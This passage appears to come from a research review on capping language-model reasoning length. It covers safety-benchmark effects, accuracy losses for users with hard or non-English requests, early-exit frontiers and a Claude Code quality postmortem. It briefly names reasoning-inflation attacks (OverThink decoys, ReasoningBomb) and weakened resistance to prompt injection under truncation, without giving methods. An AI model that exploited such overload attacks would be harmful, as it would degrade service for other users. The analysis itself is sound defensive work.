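| L1, exact length | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| L1, maximum length | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Prompt to be concise | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| DPO | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% |

Length alone can't explain these results. TokenSkip and the second version of L1 produced almost equally short responses, but L1 lost about 11 points on HarmBench, while TokenSkip lost 3.5. Asking models to be concise made their responses longer and less safe. With 400 prompts, differences of 3 or 4 points may be chance, but L1's loss is harder to attribute to chance, especially as it also did worse on AgentHarm. Zeng and colleagues list TokenSkip as a training-free method, whereas Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their models for it, so the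 TokenSkip result may not apply to the original version.

Shorter responses can also be safer. On another 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DPO cut the average response on HarmBench from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%.

Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with budget forcing, and cutting its reasoning to 100 tokens left its refusal rate at about 70%. The benchmarks differ, but the contrast with L1 suggests that retraining did more damage than shorter reasoning. This may not hold for prompt injection, because truncation clearly weakened QwQ-32B, and Zeng and colleagues did not test the briefer models against injected instructions.

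## What do legitimate users lose?

A limit on reasoning prevents some users from getting a correct answer even when nobody is attacking. Operators can easily overlook this because most requests never reach the limit, and the few that do barely change average accuracy.

### How an average hides the loss

Suppose that a service receives 100 requests. The 95 easy ones take 1,000 reasoning tokens each and the five hard ones take 15,000. With no limit, the model gets all the easy requests and four of the hard ones right. The operator then sets a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens. The server can either stop there without an answer or force one, and we can assume that one of the five forced answers is right. At an invented speed of 100 tokens per second, the results are:

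| Measure | No limit | Limit, no answer | Limit, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Accuracy on hard requests | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Average reasoning time | 17 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Reasoning time for hard requests | 150 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Answer failures | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The limit reduces total reasoning by about a third and average accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. The median reasoning time is 10 seconds in all three cases, so an operator who watches the median sees no change. But users with hard requests lose most or all of their correct answers.

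Forcing the model to answer means that no request ends without an answer, but four of the five hard requests now end in a wrong one. A user will notice a missing answer but may not notice a wrong one. If all five requests came from the same engineering firm, that customer would bear the entire loss.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separate the two groups with a simple formula:

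average accuracy = F × a₁ + (1 − F) × a₂

F is the share of requests that finish within the limit, a₁ is the accuracy of those requests, and a₂ is the accuracy of the rest. In the example with forced answers, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 20% = 96%.

In one test, Qwen3-8B was limited to 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem. Its overall accuracy was 56.9%, but 99.0% of the responses it finished were correct, compared with 31.8% of those it didn't. It finished only 37.4% of its responses.

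### Which requests lose the most

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, cut the reasoning of seven recent models at 1,500 tokens and made them answer. The models were all available through a commercial service in autumn 2026, and included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Flash. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell much more on the hard questions:

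| Difficulty | Full reasoning | Cut at 1,500 tokens | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.1% | 67.5% | −1.6 |
| Middle | 67.7% | 63.1% | −4.6 |
| Hard | 61.0% | 45.4% | −15.6 |

Of the 167 hard questions, 157 were in science or engineering, so a limit like this would mostly affect users in those fields. Wang and colleagues added the breakdown by difficulty after their main results and call it exploratory, but the differences are large and follow the expected order.

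The share of requests that a limit interrupts is a poor measure of the harm it does. The models finished about 36% of their runs within 1,500 tokens on both GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. Stopping the reasoning at that point lowered accuracy by 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.4 points on MedXpertQA, where the later reasoning contributed little.

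Even a generous limit can affect some users far more than others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports how often eight models reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, no model reached it on more than 0.9% of responses. On the harder AIME problems, the four reasoning models reached it on 6.8% to 11.4%.

Upgrading a model without changing the token limit can also make the service worse. Nie and colleagues found that, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, the larger and newer Qwen3.5-27B got 18.4% of the problems right, compared with 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. The larger model wrote longer traces and finished only 0.7% of its responses within the limit.

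### The same limit in different languages

A token limit can be stricter in one language than in another, because the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, produces more tokens for some languages. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, found that Qwen3-8B's tokeniser produced 2.55 times as many tokens for Thai as for the same text in English. The ratio was 1.94 for Swahili and 1.56 for German.

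They then gave the model school-level word problems in each language. With a limit of 256 tokens, it got 6.2% of the Thai problems right. Multiplying the limit by the Thai ratio, to 652 tokens, raised accuracy by 38.9 points. But at a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same adjustment added only 0.15 points, because 1,024 tokens were already enough for nearly every problem the model could solve. On harder problems, which need longer reasoning, the gap would presumably persist at higher limits.

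The tokeniser's ratio alone does not predict which users will reach the limit first. Swahili has a higher ratio than German, but the median answer appeared after 206 tokens in Swahili, 270 in German and 377 in Thai.

*mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, found that Claude generated about twice as many tokens in Thai as in English at the same effort setting. If that ratio held on other tasks, a 4,000-token limit would give a Thai speaker the equivalent of about 2,000 tokens in English. The customer would also pay about twice as much for output. GPT used 1.69 times as many tokens for Greek as for German, and its accuracy was 5.3 points lower in Greek.

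Truncated reasoning may also be less useful in languages with little training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that truncated traces led to correct answers less often in Swahili than in English or Chinese. However, *EfficientXLang* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and other models often used fewer tokens when they reasoned in languages other than English, so an operator has to measure how often reasoning in each language reaches the limit on its own service.

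*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, argues that a budget counted in words is fairer than one counted in tokens. But a word budget protects less well against overload, because the hardware still has to process every token, and an attacker could write in whichever language gets the largest token allowance.

### How much reasoning could a service remove?

Several of the researchers behind RPDI-EE, the early-exit method that tracks changes in entropy, have tried to measure how much reasoning a perfect stopping rule could save. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, introduce a benchmark called OTBench, which they built as follows:

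1. A model reasons about a question for up to 32,768 tokens, and the software saves the trace.
2. The software splits the trace at blank lines and merges short blocks until the steps average about 256 tokens.
3. It cuts the trace at the end of each step, closes the reasoning and has the model answer 16 times. The share of correct answers is the accuracy at that point. The software also tests the model with no reasoning and with the complete trace.
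4. The earliest point with the highest accuracy becomes the reference point for that trace.

The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Each model produced 16 traces per question.

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the reference point, and the complete trace was 9.0 points less accurate than the trace at that point. Both figures are probably too high, because the reference point is the best of many noisy measurements and so looks better than it is. With four answers at each point instead of 16, the figures would have been 74.7% and 11.1 points, which suggests that more than 16 answers would have lowered them further.

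Guan and colleagues used these measurements to calculate a token-accuracy frontier for three strategies, meaning the best average accuracy that each could reach with a given number of tokens. Full reasoning averaged 72.3%:

| Strategy | What it chooses | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No reasoning or full reasoning for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
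| Fixed budgets | One token limit for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | About 81% |

These are ideal results, because the calculation picks each stopping point after checking which answers were correct. The "fixed budgets" strategy also sets a separate limit for every question, which is far more flexible than one limit for a whole service. By definition, early exit does at least as well as fixed budgets, and fixed budgets do at least as well as routing, because each strategy can make any choice the next one allows. The experiment therefore measures only the size of the gaps. The selection effect that inflates the reference point probably also inflates the results for early exit the most, because it has the most stopping points to choose from.

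The researchers then adapted one published method for each strategy: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for fixed budgets and ThinkBrake for early exit. Each method fell below the frontier for its strategy. The token counts also did not include the computation needed to decide when to stop.

Even a method on the frontier could leave some users with worse answers, because the frontier maximises average accuracy. Such a method can lose accuracy on the questions whose correct answers take the most tokens and make up for it on questions where full reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Routing mistakes would also reduce accuracy much more on some questions than on others. With no reasoning, the models' accuracy averaged 13.1% on AIME and 69.1% on MATH-500, compared with 67.2% and 94.6% with full reasoning.

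What a user loses can also depend on chance. The share of tokens after the reference point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces by the same model on the same question. Someone who asks the same question twice might therefore get a good answer before the limit only once.

OTBench's questions are ordinary benchmark tasks, so its frontiers don't measure how well any of the three strategies would limit reasoning on a prompt designed to prolong it.

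### Three changes to Claude Code

The clearest public example from a live service concerns Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, traces complaints about quality to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Purpose | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | Shorten waits that made the interface look frozen | Slightly lower results in internal tests; users found it less intelligent | Reversed April 7 |
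| Older reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | Make resuming a session faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive | Bug fixed April 10 |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 | Reduce wordy output | A 3% drop in one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Reversed April 20 |

In its tests of the first change, Anthropic had found "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". This may have been accurate on average, but we can learn little from it about the minority of tasks that needed more reasoning. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

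The change that introduced the deletion bug was meant to save computation, but it seems to have made sessions use more. Each deletion changed the start of the conversation, so the service could no longer reuse its cached results. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The instruction to be brief set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing before release showed no loss of quality. Anthropic found the 3% drop only afterwards, when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. It had also made other changes to the prompt alongside the instruction, and says the combination hurt coding quality.

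Outside evidence supports the complaints but doesn't establish their cause. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that this shift began in late February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning trace from users without reducing the reasoning itself.

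The case can't show how a defence would perform, because no attack was involved. The first two changes were both active from March 26 to April 7 and affected different parts of the traffic, making it hard to tell which one caused a given complaint. The second was a bug that discarded reasoning without summarising it, so it doesn't test a designed compression method. The only measured loss comes from an evaluation that Anthropic does not name. The case does show that an experienced developer's tests can miss a loss that users notice.

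### Letting users choose the effort

An effort setting lets people with hard problems ask for more reasoning and lets others have faster answers. Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in September 2026:

| Effort | GPQA-Diamond, average tokens | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | MedXpertQA, average tokens | MedXpertQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
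| None | 123 | 64.9% | 69 | 42.4% |
| Low | 559 | 85.1% | 331 | 53.4% |
| Medium | 1,207 | 88.1% | 593 | 53.2% |
| High | 2,006 | 88.1% | 924 | 53.0% |

A scientist would gain about 3 points of accuracy by choosing medium effort instead of low, while a doctor would gain nothing. High effort used many more tokens than medium and was no more accurate on either set. These results are averages, so some questions may still need high effort.

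The default setting matters more than the range of options. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, medium. Perhaps medium was enough for many of them, or perhaps they never connected their problems with the setting. According to Nolan, people paying for the Pro version of Claude's desktop application or of Cowork, a related product, couldn't change the default in April 2026.

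An attacker can choose high effort as well, so each level still needs a hard limit.

### Telling users that the reasoning was cut

A notice lets the user doubt a forced answer or try again, but only if the user sees it. Cherny said a pop-up in Claude Code had announced the lower default, and another spokesperson pointed to the list of updates, but many users complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change.

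Automated systems need a notice that software can read. InfoQ quotes a user who warned that quality drops in automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Many interfaces already report when a response stops because of its length, but a forced answer may look like a normal completion, so the operator would have to add a separate flag for it. Neither Anthropic nor the truncation studies measured whether notices help users catch wrong answers.

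There is limited evidence that telling the model its limit improves accuracy. Goyal and Ray kept the actual limit at 2,048 tokens, which was high enough not to matter, and changed only the number stated in the prompt. Stating 128 instead of 2,048 raised accuracy on the Thai problems from 58.1% to 63.2%. The other three comparisons showed no statistically significant effect, so this result is not a basis for setting budgets.

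### Continuing on request

A server could save the trace at the limit and let the user ask it to continue, instead of ending the request. In Wang and colleagues' test, full reasoning was more accurate than a forced answer by 15.6 points on the hard SuperGPQA questions and 1.6 points on the easy ones. Those gaps are a rough estimate of the accuracy that continuation could recover if every user asked for it. None of these studies tested continuation.

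If all five users with hard requests in the first example continued, the service would generate 170,000 tokens again and save nothing. It saves tokens only when users decide they don't need more. Letting users choose could work well against OverThink's decoys, because a user who asked a simple question and sees that the model has used 4,000 tokens has good reason to stop.

A ReasoningBomb attacker would ask to continue every time, so the operator has to count continued reasoning towards the account's total allowance. The server also has to either keep the saved trace's key-value cache in memory or process the trace again before the model can continue.

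### Tightening limits only under load

A limit that tightens only when the service is busy, as LASER's does, leaves most users unaffected most of the time. If the 4,000-token limit in the first example applied to a tenth of all requests, the service would interrupt one request in 200 instead of one in 20.

People who use the service at busy times would bear all of that loss, and they may be the same people every day. Nolan reports that Anthropic's stricter usage limits at peak hours drew complaints. The tighter limit would also stay in force throughout an attack, when a notice and the option to continue later would be especially useful.

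### Getting a better answer from less reasoning

When a reasoning limit has to be low, an operator can still reserve separate tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues tested this on MATH-500. With 2,048 tokens for reasoning, the limit interrupted 91% of traces, and the separate allowance raised accuracy by 12.2 points. With 4,096 tokens, the limit interrupted 55% of traces, and the gain was 2.2 points.

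Another model can also give the answer. Wang and colleagues passed the question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace to Jev, a small, cheap model that chooses among fixed options without writing text. Jev answered 56.1% of the hard SuperGPQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% when the original model had to answer. Across all five benchmarks, the estimated time per question fell from 72.6 seconds with full reasoning to 16.5 seconds. But Jev works only when the possible answers are known in advance. It also got 68.0% right on average with no trace, so some of the gain may come from its own knowledge rather than the unfinished reasoning.

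For easy requests, switching reasoning off can work better than cutting it short. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B got 56.9% right with reasoning. Without reasoning, it got 93.1% right and used a third as many tokens. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports a similar result on AIME, where a Gemini model got 67% right with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning.

An operator that controls its own model can train it to finish sooner. In tests on ordinary questions in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 2,048-token limit interrupted 93.3% of a small Qwen model's responses and cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Two versions trained to reason briefly also used about 2,000 tokens on average, but scored 61.0% and 62.3%.
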